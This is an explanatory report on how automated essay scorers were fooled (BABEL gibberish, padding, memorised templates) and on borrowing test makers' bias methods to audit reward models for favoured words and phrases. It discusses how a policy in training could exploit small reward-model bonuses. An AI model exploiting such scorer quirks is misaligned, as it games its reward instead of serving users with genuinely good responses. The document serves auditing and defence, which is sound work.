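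Another ETS study from 2014, by Bejar, Flor and colleagues, looked at vocabulary alone. As Cahill and colleagues describe it, the researchers had a computer replace a random selection of up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because few words were replaced. As Perelman objects, 5% of a 200-word essay is ten words. Rounding may also have hidden small effects. ETS rounds e-rater's scores to whole points when it compares them with human scores. If Bejar and colleagues used rounded scores too, a synonym that added a tenth of a point would usually have left the score unchanged. Automatic replacement can also produce a word that doesn't fit its sentence, and any penalty for that would hide some of the reward for using a rarer word.

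### Nonsense that scored well

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language), a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the claim that a reprimand should be "rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic". The team based the design largely on published descriptions of e-rater's features and built the program in four weekly meetings.

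Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a website where ETS sold practice GRE tests scored by e-rater. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6.

The essays clearly show that e-rater could not tell sense from nonsense, but they are weaker evidence about vocabulary. Perelman made his essays longer by generating two on the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together, and 14 of the 16 that received a 6 were between 950 and 999 words long. Length may have raised their scores as much as words like "rapacious" did. A student would also not have got a 6 for such an essay on the real exam, where a human reader scores every essay too. Cahill and colleagues note that when e-rater's score is far from the human one, ETS sends the essay to more readers and typically discards e-rater's score.

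Cahill and colleagues then ran a much larger test, using BABEL to generate 106,239 essays on 100 topics from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The program already had warning flags for suspicious essays, such as off-topic or repetitive ones, but none of the BABEL essays triggered one. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on most of the tasks, though still much higher than the essays deserved.

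A classifier trained to distinguish BABEL essays from honest student essays with similar e-rater scores made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it had not seen in training. It used the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It could separate the two groups because BABEL essays have extreme values on these features. On the feature that measures vocabulary sophistication, they did not overlap with the honest essays. E-rater's regression keeps raising the score as a good feature increases, however extreme the value, whereas the classifier could learn that real students don't write that way.

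They also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see whether it would flag innocent students. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives the number as 76, which covers only one of the five tasks.) Human readers had given one of the flagged essays a 2 and had either given the rest the lowest score or judged them unscorable. In practice, a flag would send an essay to another human reader.

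Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. But students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he argued that the detector would almost certainly miss this. He also pointed out that the scores remained high. On one of the English proficiency tasks, the 2016 version still gave nearly all the nonsense essays a 5.

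The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write such essays, and they say that developers also need features that capture more of what makes writing good. One measure they tried was the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower on this than honest essays, with little overlap on four of the tasks but a good deal on the fifth. Perelman is right that a detector for complete nonsense leaves the reward for rare words in place. But his experiment doesn't show that an otherwise ordinary essay would gain much from a moderate number of them. Bejar and colleagues may have used too few rare words to matter, and BABEL used more than any student did. Neither tested the range in between, where coached students would fall.

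### Memorised templates

Perelman cites a 2012 study in which ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long passages. A human reader who recognised such a passage as slightly off topic would mark it down, while e-rater would score it well for grammar and structure. The researchers did not test this possible explanation.

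The publisher Pearson has since studied memorised text on its own English exam. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes ready-made essays, called templates, that circulate online with gaps for the topic. One begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing", followed by the topic of the question. Like BABEL essays, templates are full of advanced vocabulary and linking phrases, but a person wrote them and a student can memorise them.

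Samant and colleagues built a detector that compares each essay with the question and a list of known templates, and measures how much of the text matches neither. They trained it on 213 essays and tested it on 106. It caught 32 of the 55 test essays that human experts had marked as heavily templated, and flagged no others. All 32 flags were correct, but with so few, the share of correct flags in regular use could plausibly be as low as about 91%. Many of the essays it missed used templates that were not on the list.

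The human experts also had trouble spotting templates. Readers usually give the student the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays. Raters who compare two chatbot responses have a similar problem. A stock phrase may look good in a single response, and they can't tell from the two responses that the chatbot uses it all the time.

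After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged began to fall. The company found that test takers had switched to new templates, while online influencers spread the word that the algorithm had changed. Detections jumped after each update to the detector, then fell again. The one improvement Samant and colleagues see is that online advice increasingly tells students that a template alone won't earn a high score and that they also need to answer the question in correct English.

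### Scorers built on language models

A scorer that processes the meaning of text should be harder to fool with gibberish or repetition, and Walsh and Ivan's results partly support this. They work for Acuity Insights, a company whose test asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. The company's scorer uses a large language model to look for signs of skills such as collaboration, then uses a regression to convert these findings into a score from 1 to 5. The test is not meant to measure writing quality, so ideally neither vocabulary nor spelling would affect the score.

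Walsh and Ivan used essentially the ETS method. They took 545 real responses, edited them in various ways and scored them again. These are the results for added text, where the effect size is the average change divided by a standard deviation:

| Text added to each response | Average length in words | Average score | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the response | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
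| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Repetition, which had worked so well on e-rater, now lowered the score. Newer technology in general doesn't explain the change, because Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which repetition raised another modern neural scorer's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

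The stock sentence is the closest the study comes to testing a pet phrase. Adding it raised scores by 0.17 points on average. The summary of the situation added more than three times as many words but barely raised scores, so length alone does not explain the stock sentence's effect. It is less clear whether the scorer was wrong to reward the sentence. Being respectful is relevant to the skills the test measures, and a student who writes the sentence may mean it, but it would fit almost any of the situations. Adding the sentence also made scores less spread out, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence.

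They also had a language model rewrite the responses with simpler or more complex words and sentences. They conclude that this made little difference, and the effects are very small between versions up to about six school grades apart in reading level. Over the full range, though, the average score rises fairly steadily, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were also about seven words shorter than the most complex ones, so some of the gap may reflect lost content. The rest may reflect a weak preference for sophisticated language, which the scorer's designers meant to avoid.

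This result comes from one scorer on one test, and scorers based on language models have different weaknesses. For example, the near-empty openers that Zhao and colleagues used to fool generative reward models would not have earned a high score from e-rater.

### From students to policies

The ETS method needs only a set of responses and a scorer that can rescore them after editing, so an auditor can apply it to a reward model almost unchanged. The history also suggests how heavily to edit the responses. An auditor who adds a favoured word once, as in an ordinary answer, would learn about as much as Bejar and colleagues did from changing 5% of the words. But training may push the policy to use the word in every paragraph, producing text for which the reward model has seen few or no human judgements. E-rater similarly had few or no human scores for essays like BABEL's, and it still gave them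 high scores.

Flagging particular phrases is also a limited remedy for a reward model. If the scorer still rewards the general style, a policy that loses points for one phrase can switch to another, as Pearson's test takers did.

The main difference is how often the writer gets feedback. A student may take an exam a few times and receives one score for a whole essay, with no indication of which words helped. The student would probably never notice a 0.17-point advantage amid the ordinary variation between attempts. A policy in training gets a score for every response it writes, and over that many samples even a slight bonus can make a word much more common. A developer about to train a policy therefore cannot ignore a bonus this small, though a test publisher reasonably can because students are unlikely to discover it.

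## How test makers tell item bias from real differences

An exam question can be harder for one group of students for reasons unrelated to the subject of the exam. A percentage problem about batting averages, for example, gives baseball fans an advantage on a maths test. Test publishers try to find such questions and fix or remove them. An auditor has a similar problem when a reward model gives high scores to responses containing a certain word, because those responses may simply be better.

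### Why a raw gap does not show bias

Suppose a maths question is fair, in that weak students get it right 40% of the time and strong students 80%, whichever group they belong to. If 60% of the students in one group are strong but only 40% in the other, the first group will get it right 64% of the time and the second 56%. The eight-point gap reflects a real difference in how much maths the two groups know. Something unfair, such as worse schools, may have caused that difference, but rewriting the question won't remove the difference.

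Test makers therefore compare students of equal ability. A question, or *item*, shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if equally able students from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from *impact*, a difference in ability between groups. The gap on the fair maths question comes from impact, and the question has no DIF.

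Nobody can observe ability directly, so test makers need a *matching variable*, a measure they use to decide which students count as equally able. This is usually the total score on the exam, or the total on all items except the one they are studying.

### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

To detect DIF, ETS uses a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical research. It compares a *reference group*, often the majority, with a *focal group*, which the test maker suspects is at a disadvantage. The analyst divides students into strata by the matching variable and counts right and wrong answers in each. Here is an invented example with two strata:

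| Stratum | Reference: right | Reference: wrong | Focal: right | Focal: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low scorers | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| High scorers | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

Among low scorers, the reference group's odds of a right answer (40 to 60) are 1.56 times the focal group's (30 to 70), and among high scorers 1.71 times. The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines the strata into one odds ratio, α. With N for the number of students in a stratum:

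α = sum of (reference right × focal wrong / N) ÷ sum of (focal right × reference wrong / N)

The top is 40 × 70/200 + 80 × 30/200 = 26 and the bottom is 30 × 60/200 + 70 × 20/200 = 16, so α = 1.625. ETS then converts this to its own scale of item difficulty, called delta:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 · ln(α)

This gives −1.14. A negative value means that the item favours the reference group. ETS sorts items into three categories by the size of the value, ignoring its sign:

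| Category | Size of MH D-DIF |
| --- | --- |
| A (negligible) | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B (intermediate) | At least 1 and significantly different from 0, but either below 1.5 or not significantly greater than 1 |
| C (large) | At least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

The standard error in the example is about 0.52, so the result is 2.2 standard errors from zero. That is significant at the 5% level, which puts the item in category B. With half as many students and the same percentages, the result would not be significant and the item would go into category A. An item can therefore also be labeled "negligible" because too few students took it to detect a difference.

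In this example the two groups are equally able, with half of each in the high stratum, so the raw gap of 60% to 50% reflects the item's greater difficulty for focal students. If three-quarters of the focal group were in the high stratum, its overall success rate would also be 60%, and the raw gap would vanish even though the item would still be harder for focal students at every level.

The categories can both miss real DIF and flag items that don't have it. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. This is partly because an item whose true value is exactly 1.5 will get an estimate below 1.5 about half the time, however many students take it. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the test maker ACT, warns that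 when the method flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of the flags may be false alarms.

A flag doesn't prove bias either. According to *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), it shows a difference between equally able students, and someone still has to examine the item and decide whether the difference belongs in the test.

### When the effect depends on ability

In the example, the focal group does worse in both strata, and by a similar amount on the odds scale. DIF is *uniform* if the difference in log-odds between the groups is the same at every level of ability, and *non-uniform* if it varies. Wallin and Huang write the difference for a student of ability θ as

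difference in log-odds = δ + γθ

where δ is a constant advantage or disadvantage and γ is the amount by which it changes with ability. DIF is uniform if γ is zero and δ is not.

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. Suppose 50 of the 100 low scorers in the focal group had answered correctly, instead of 30. The focal group's success rate would then be ten percentage points higher than the reference group's among low scorers and ten points lower among high scorers. The top of the formula becomes 10 + 12 and the bottom 15 + 7, so α is 1 and MH D-DIF is zero. A logistic regression can detect this pattern if it includes a term that lets the gap between groups change with the matching variable.

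A reward model could easily have a preference of this kind. The stock sentence that Walsh and Ivan added to students' responses seems to have helped weak responses more than strong ones. If a phrase raised the scores of bad answers and lowered those of good ones, its average effect could be close to zero, and an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the preference.

### Biased items in the matching variable

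Using total scores to judge individual items is somewhat circular, because the total includes any biased items. Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with a five-item test. Three items are fair, and the other two give the focal group advantages of 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If a test maker matches students on all five items, focal students' totals will be too high for their ability, so the analysis will pair them with reference students who are more able. The fair items will then look biased against the focal group.

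The usual remedy is *purification*. The test maker removes the items that look most biased from the matching variable, repeats the analysis, and continues until the set stops changing. The table shows roughly how this works in the five-item test, assuming that the analysis treats the items in the matching variable as fair on average:

| Items in the matching variable | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
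| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 only | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

Purification leads from the first row to the third, which is correct. The last row shows the result if the test maker mistakenly trusts item 5. The three fair items look badly biased, item 5 looks fair, and the focal group's ability appears 0.8 higher than it is. Wallin and Huang show that the last two rows predict exactly the same pattern of answers, so no amount of data from this test could show which is right.

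To choose between them, a test maker has to make an assumption about DIF in general, commonly that there is little of it. The sizes add up to 1.4 in the third row and 2.6 in the last, so this assumption favours the third row. The assumption fails if most items are biased in the same direction. If three of the five items gave the focal group an advantage of 0.8 and two were fair, the two fair items would look like the exceptions, and purification would remove them first.

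Zwick found that purification improves detection when most DIF runs in one direction but can make it worse when DIF is balanced. This is presumably because balanced biases already cancel out in the total, and removing an item from only one side upsets the balance. She recommends purifying when the pattern is unknown.

If all five items gave the focal group the same advantage of 0.8, every estimate in the table would be zero. The focal group would look more able, and the test results alone could not reveal the bias. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives the general result that DIF cannot be separated from a real difference in ability unless the test maker knows that at least one item is fair or makes some other assumption.

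### Tracing DIF to words

Reviewers often can't work out why an item favours one group. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) tried to identify the words responsible. They used 42,180 English and maths items from US state exams for grades 3 to 11. Students had already answered all the items, so Maeda and Lu could calculate DIF in the ordinary way. They then trained language models to predict DIF for eight pairs of groups from the text of each item, and used SHAP, a standard technique, to estimate how much each word contributed to each prediction.

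The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys (R² = .32), but only 4% between Native American and White students. The second comparison had far less data, with 4,682 items and an average of 166 Native American students per item. For the other six pairs, the predictions explained between 8% and 20%.

Words that predicted an advantage for girls included "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings", while those that predicted an advantage for boys included "growth", "rounded" and "nearest". These words mostly show what kind of question a student is answering. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score, who must then do better on something else. A writing item will then show DIF in favour of girls, even though the exam should test writing. They conclude that many of the words associated with DIF reflect content the test was designed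 to cover, and that removing that content would be a mistake.

They drew this conclusion from lists of the top words, without checking each flagged item against the test's plan. Some of the listed words, such as "two" and "for", look like noise. But the conclusion is plausible, and it would explain why human reviewers so often find nothing wrong with a flagged item. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron", which tended to predict an advantage for White students, would be harder to defend on these grounds, because a maths exam isn't meant to test familiarity with particular names.

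Maeda and Lu also warn that the associations are correlational. If the phrase "read the following story" predicts DIF, deleting it might leave the DIF unchanged, because one group may be better at reading stories. When they replaced the most influential words with a blank marker, the predictions usually changed in the expected direction. This shows which words the prediction model relies on, but not how students would have answered the altered items.

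### Experiments on test items

Finding out how students would have answered the altered item requires giving it to them. Scheuneman (1985) did this on the GRE in *Exploration of Causes of Bias in Test Items*. She tested 16 specific hypotheses, drawn from seven general ideas, about which features of an item affect Black and White test takers differently. ETS wrote items in pairs, with the suspect feature present in one version and missing or modified in the other. ETS put the two versions in separate test sections and distributed the sections so that the groups taking them differed only by chance.

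This design avoids much of the trouble with matching variables. Suppose a feature lowers White test takers' success rate by two percentage points and Black test takers' by ten. A gap in ability between the groups can't explain the eight-point difference, because any such gap affects both versions. The analysis also doesn't depend on a total score that other biased items may have distorted.

Ten of the 16 hypotheses showed such a difference between the groups. But the effects were complicated, and Scheuneman thought that other factors she hadn't controlled were also influencing the results. Most hypotheses had only five or six items, and it is difficult to change one feature of a question without changing anything else.

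In *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning*, Schmitt, Holland and Dorans (1992) describe how to combine two kinds of study. Researchers first look for patterns in existing items, then test the promising patterns on specially written items with random assignment. *Differential Item Functioning for Minority Examinees on the SAT* reports a typical pattern from existing items. Those containing homographs (words such as "bark" that have one spelling and several unrelated meanings) tended to disadvantage Asian, Hispanic and Black test takers. In an experiment, researchers could replace the homograph with a word that has only one meaning and check whether the disadvantage shrinks.

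In *Revising SAT-Verbal Items to Eliminate Differential Item Functioning*, Curley and Schmitt (1993) rewrote 23 SAT items with extreme DIF and gave the new versions to students. DIF generally fell, and the cause often seemed to be the particular terms in the question or the correct answer, rather than the reasoning the item was supposed to test. Some of the fall probably had nothing to do with the rewriting, because items chosen for their extreme values usually look less extreme the second time, since chance contributed to the first result. Giving the old versions again alongside the new ones would have shown how much of the fall was due to the rewriting.

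These experiments are the closest precursors of the matched pair. Test makers have to compare different people, because a student who has answered one version of a question will remember it when answering the other. The matched pair avoids this problem because a reward model does not retain the last response it scored, so the auditor can have it score two versions of the same response and compare the scores.

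### Applying DIF to reward models

To apply DIF to a reward model, the auditor treats responses as the students. The terms correspond as follows:

| In testing | In a reward-model audit |
| --- | --- |
| The student's group | Whether the response contains the word |
| Ability | The quality of the response |
| Matching variable, such as total score | Independent judges' ratings of quality |
| A right or wrong answer | Whether the reward model prefers the response to a fixed alternative |

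Suppose judges have sorted 400 responses into weak and strong, and half of each group contains "nuanced". The reward model compares each response with a standard answer to the same prompt. Weak responses win 40% of the time with the word and 30% without it, while strong responses win 80% with it and 70% without it. These are the numbers from the exam example, so α is again 1.625, this time in favour of responses with the word. The reward model seems to prefer "nuanced" even among responses of equal quality. OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without "goblin" was similar, but it matched them by task and not by quality.

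In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) carried out this type of analysis on language models that rate text. They asked nine models how hateful social media comments were, and used earlier ratings by thousands of people to place each comment on a scale of hatefulness. They then checked whether each model rated comments about one group more harshly than equally hateful comments about another. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected.

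That result depends on the human scale. If people had been too slow to recognise hatred of Muslims, the models would look oversensitive even if they were right. An audit of a reward model has the same weakness. If the judges like the word "nuanced", they will give higher ratings to responses that contain it, and some or all of the reward model's preference will disappear when the auditor matches on those ratings. A second reward model trained on the same preference data would be an even worse judge. A test maker can at least compare one item with the others, but the auditor has only the judges and has to decide whose judgement to use as the standard.

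Random errors in the ratings can also make a reward model appear to prefer a word that it ignores. Suppose that 80% of responses with the word are really strong, compared with 50% of those without it, and that judges misclassify one response in five. Among responses judged strong, 94% of those with the word really are strong, compared with 80% of those without it. Among responses judged weak, 50% of those with the word are really strong, compared with 20% of those without it. If the reward model ignores the word and gives strong responses one point more than weak ones, responses with the word will still score higher on average, by 0.14 among those judged strong and 0.30 among those judged weak. These false preferences are about as large as the 0.25 bonus for "Hope this helps!" in the egg example. A total score based on dozens of items reduces this kind of error, but an auditor may have only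 one or two ratings per response.

Matched pairs avoid the problem because the auditor creates the groups by adding a word to a response or taking it out. The auditor therefore doesn't need quality ratings to know that the two versions are otherwise the same. Scheuneman had to vary the questions instead, because nobody can change a student's background and leave everything else about the student as it was.

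But a matched pair detects a lexical preference, while a DIF analysis comes closer to measuring lexical bias. Unlike a student's group, which is not part of the student's ability, a word is part of the response and can make it better or worse. In the goldfish poem, where every sentence had to start with g, a matched pair would show a preference for "Golden" over "Bright", but judges would also mark the "Bright" version down. A DIF analysis compares responses of equal quality, so it would count only a preference that went beyond what the judges' ratings justified. An auditor can get some of the benefits of both methods by collecting separate quality ratings for the two versions of each pair.

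Counting wins also discards information, since a reward model gives each response a score. Test makers have a version of DIF for questions with more than two possible marks, and it works on reward scores too. As Maeda and Lu describe it, the analyst finds the difference between the groups' average marks in each stratum, averages these differences with more weight on strata with more focal students, and divides by the standard deviation of the marks. An effect below 0.17 counts as negligible, and a statistically significant effect of 0.25 or more counts as large.

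Auditors who borrow the method should not also borrow the ETS categories. In log-odds, the units of a Bradley–Terry score difference, category B begins at 0.43 and category C at 0.64, according to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* By that standard, a bonus of 0.42 for a word is negligible, but under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.05, it would take the word from 0.5% of responses to about 96%.

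## Finding the words and phrases to test

A matched pair can show that a reward model prefers "nuanced", but only if someone thinks to test that word. OpenAI caught its models' goblin references partly because one researcher happened to notice a few. More systematic ways to find candidate words and phrases range from counting words in the preference data, which takes an afternoon, to examining the reward model's internals.

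### Counting words

The cheapest method is to look for words that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Ranking words by the ratio of the two counts works badly, because the top of the list fills up with words that appeared three times in one group and never in the other. Monroe and colleagues published a common remedy in 2008. It adds a prior count α to both counts, based on how common the word is in ordinary text, and divides the result by its standard error. If a word occurs c times in the chosen responses and r times in the rejected ones, and the two groups are about equally long, then approximately

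z = log((c + α) / (r + α)) ÷ √(1/(c + α) + 1/(r + α))

A word with 6 uses in chosen responses, 2 in rejected ones and a prior count of 5 gets a z-score of 0.9. A word with 600 uses in chosen responses, 450 in rejected ones and a prior count of 500 gets 3.3. The rarer word has the larger ratio of chosen to rejected uses, but the more common word is a much better candidate for testing. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) used this statistic to find the words that most distinguished AI models' explanations for accepting a statement from their explanations for rejecting one. The same statistic can be used to compare chosen and rejected responses.

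*UNMASK* (2026) reports odds ratios instead. In a set of maths responses, those containing "step by step" had 3.75 times the odds of being chosen as those without it, and for "let me help you solve this step by step" the ratio was 22.7. The longer phrase sounds like one particular chatbot's habit, so its ratio may mostly reflect how good that chatbot was at maths. Mismatched parentheses had an odds ratio of 3.34. Judges presumably weren't looking for them, but steps numbered "1)" and "2)" might explain the result. In another set of responses, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant after correction for multiple tests. *UNMASK* points out that the responses may have had no surface differences, or the 95 patterns may have been the wrong ones to look for.

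Coarser statistics, such as average length and refusal rate, show even less, because a word that appears in 1% of responses would hardly affect them. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and both groups contained refusals at almost the same rate.

One can also count pairs instead of words. In a comment on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024), a reader did this for a public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. The string "https://" appeared only in the chosen response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940. For "I don't know", the figures were 165 and 230. If judges had been indifferent to the phrase, the gap would have had a standard error of about 20 pairs (the square root of 395), so a gap of 65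 is unlikely to be chance. But the response containing the phrase was still chosen in 42% of these pairs.

These counts describe the preference data, and the reward model's own preferences may differ. An auditor can examine those preferences more directly by sorting responses by the reward model's scores instead of by human choice, as OpenAI did for "goblin". Either way, counting can only find words that appear in the responses.

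### Scoring every token

Language models divide text into *tokens*, which are common words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks or pieces of code. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, small enough to test in full. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading open reward models by scoring every token as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000. The search requires no preference data and no prior idea of what to look for. Christian and colleagues' later work on inherited values used the same approach.

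The reward models' rankings differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, with "felicity" close behind. It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

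Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people by having the models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between two at a time. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the website's visitors it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, but one gave its top score to "Sports bra" and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An auditor therefore can't assume that the words and phrases worth testing in one reward model are the right ones to test in another.

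When the prompt asked for the "worst" thing ever instead, the main pattern reversed, and words with negative meanings scored higher than words with positive ones. But many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A sensible reward model should show this reversal, but the reversal also means that we can learn little from one prompt about how a reward model treats a word in general.

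Most of the models also gave higher scores to words that are common in English. This effect was significant in all ten models for the "best" thing ever, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Positive words tend to be more common, so the team repeated the analysis with a control for how positive or negative each word is. With that control, the effect appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". This preference for common words is the opposite of e-rater's preference for rare ones. It could also mislead an auditor who replaces "delve" with the more common "look" and attributes the whole change in score to something specific to "delve".

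The most troubling results concern words for groups of people. "Blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" question. "Black people" ranked about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th across the reward models. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mainly in unsafe, rejected responses, so that reward models learn to penalise the words themselves, but they did not check this against the training data. The human ranking came from the website's visitors, who were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, but the gap is large enough to justify matched pairs that mention these groups in ordinary sentences.

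Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-token answers, so it reveals little about a word's effect in the middle of a paragraph or about phrases of several tokens, such as "Hope this helps!" A Llama-based model has about 3 × 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, too many to score. For longer answers, the team instead started from a string of tokens and used the model's gradients to pick replacements that raised the score. One high-scoring result ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which a chatbot is unlikely to write.

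### Asking a language model for hypotheses

Wang and colleagues have a language model propose the suspects. Their method runs as a loop, once for each topic:

1. Six open chatbots answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then suggests features that set the high-scoring answers apart. (It receives the scores upside down, so it thinks it is describing bad answers and is more likely to suggest undesirable features.)
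2. Another language model rewrites the answers to add each feature, with instructions to change as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one or declares a tie.
4. The program keeps the features that best combine a large score difference with a low opinion from the judge.
5. A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the process returns to step 2.
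6. After five rounds, the researchers test the survivors on fresh prompts, using three different rewriting models. They keep features that the reward model significantly prefers and the judge significantly dislikes.

They ran this on 20 topics with Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time. After removing duplicates and features that people might not mind, they had 17 candidates from seven topics. They then tested these on another set of unseen prompts with a stricter threshold, and 10 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

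Most of the 17 concern content, such as an invented quotation from an official or advice to see a mental health professional. These are the ones closest to wording, along with the triple spaces, which are typographical. The ranges cover the three rewriting models:

| Feature | Topic | Score difference | Judge prefers it | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50% | No |
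| Starts with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36% to 41% | Yes |
| Includes a "What would change my view" sentence | Political opinions | 1.71 to 3.08 | 33% to 59% | No |
| Uses the vocabulary of cognitive psychology | AI consciousness | 0.24 to 2.22 | 21% to 29% | No |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% | Yes |

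"Hope this helps!" failed only because the judge's verdicts came out exactly even with all three rewriting models. The reward model clearly prefers the phrase, with an average score difference of about 0.92, which corresponds to a 72% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. With this judge as the reference standard, the phrase is a lexical preference but not a lexical bias. It would be a bias if the standard were that a friendly sign-off should make no difference. The psychology vocabulary failed because only one rewriting model produced a large score difference, so that model may have been changing something else as well.

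The search found "triple spaces between words" by varying a feature that lowered scores. One of the sampled responses happened to contain a typo, so the language model suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. These lowered scores by 0.40. A variation, "repeated or doubled words", lowered them by 0.76. The next, "extra spacing between words", raised them by 0.91 and led to "triple spaces between words". The early versions stayed in the search because each round discards at most 40% of the candidates for low score differences. A stricter search would have dropped them before it reached a feature that raised scores.

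The preference for triple spaces also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised scores by 2.37 for questions about conspiracy theories but lowered them by 3.68 for requests to draft a work email. Of the 20 topics, scores clearly rose in 11 and fell in seven. An auditor who had tested only emails would have reported a preference against triple spaces, and the effect of a stock phrase could easily vary by topic in the same way.

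The loop can reach phrases that counting would miss. "Hope this helps!" appeared at the end of 0.0% of the sampled responses, so it presumably entered as a variation on some other feature. The initial suggestions depend much more on the samples, and in a test with planted biases they were most reliable when some responses had the feature and others didn't. Several rounds of variation seemed to work better than one large batch with the same total of 320 candidates, but the researchers ran each version only once. The judge was the main expense, which is why they tested only one family of reward models.

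### Explaining one choice at a time

Another approach starts with a single pair of responses and tries to explain why the reward model scored one above the other. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to write short explanations, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity", and checks each one with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score.

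In one example, the prompt contains a statement that FM systems are used for entertainment, followed by a question about what is used for entertainment. Adding "According to the statement" to the lower-scoring answer, "FM system", raised its score from −1.82 to −0.62. Deleting the same phrase from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86. The reward model seems to prefer answers with this stock phrase, but the first edit also corrected "system" to "systems", which may account for some of the rise.

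The edits also provide training data for the explainer. It first learns to imitate about 4,800 sets of explanations written by GPT-4o. It then writes several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, and further training favours the explanations that passed both tests over those that didn't. On one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass both. Even a tiny score change in the right direction counts as passing a test.

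To find general preferences in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues generated explanations for 100 pairs and grouped the explanations with similar meanings. They then had language models summarise the groups and discard anything specific to one task or subject. This left 15 preferences, including direct answers, friendly rapport and a closing restatement of the main point.

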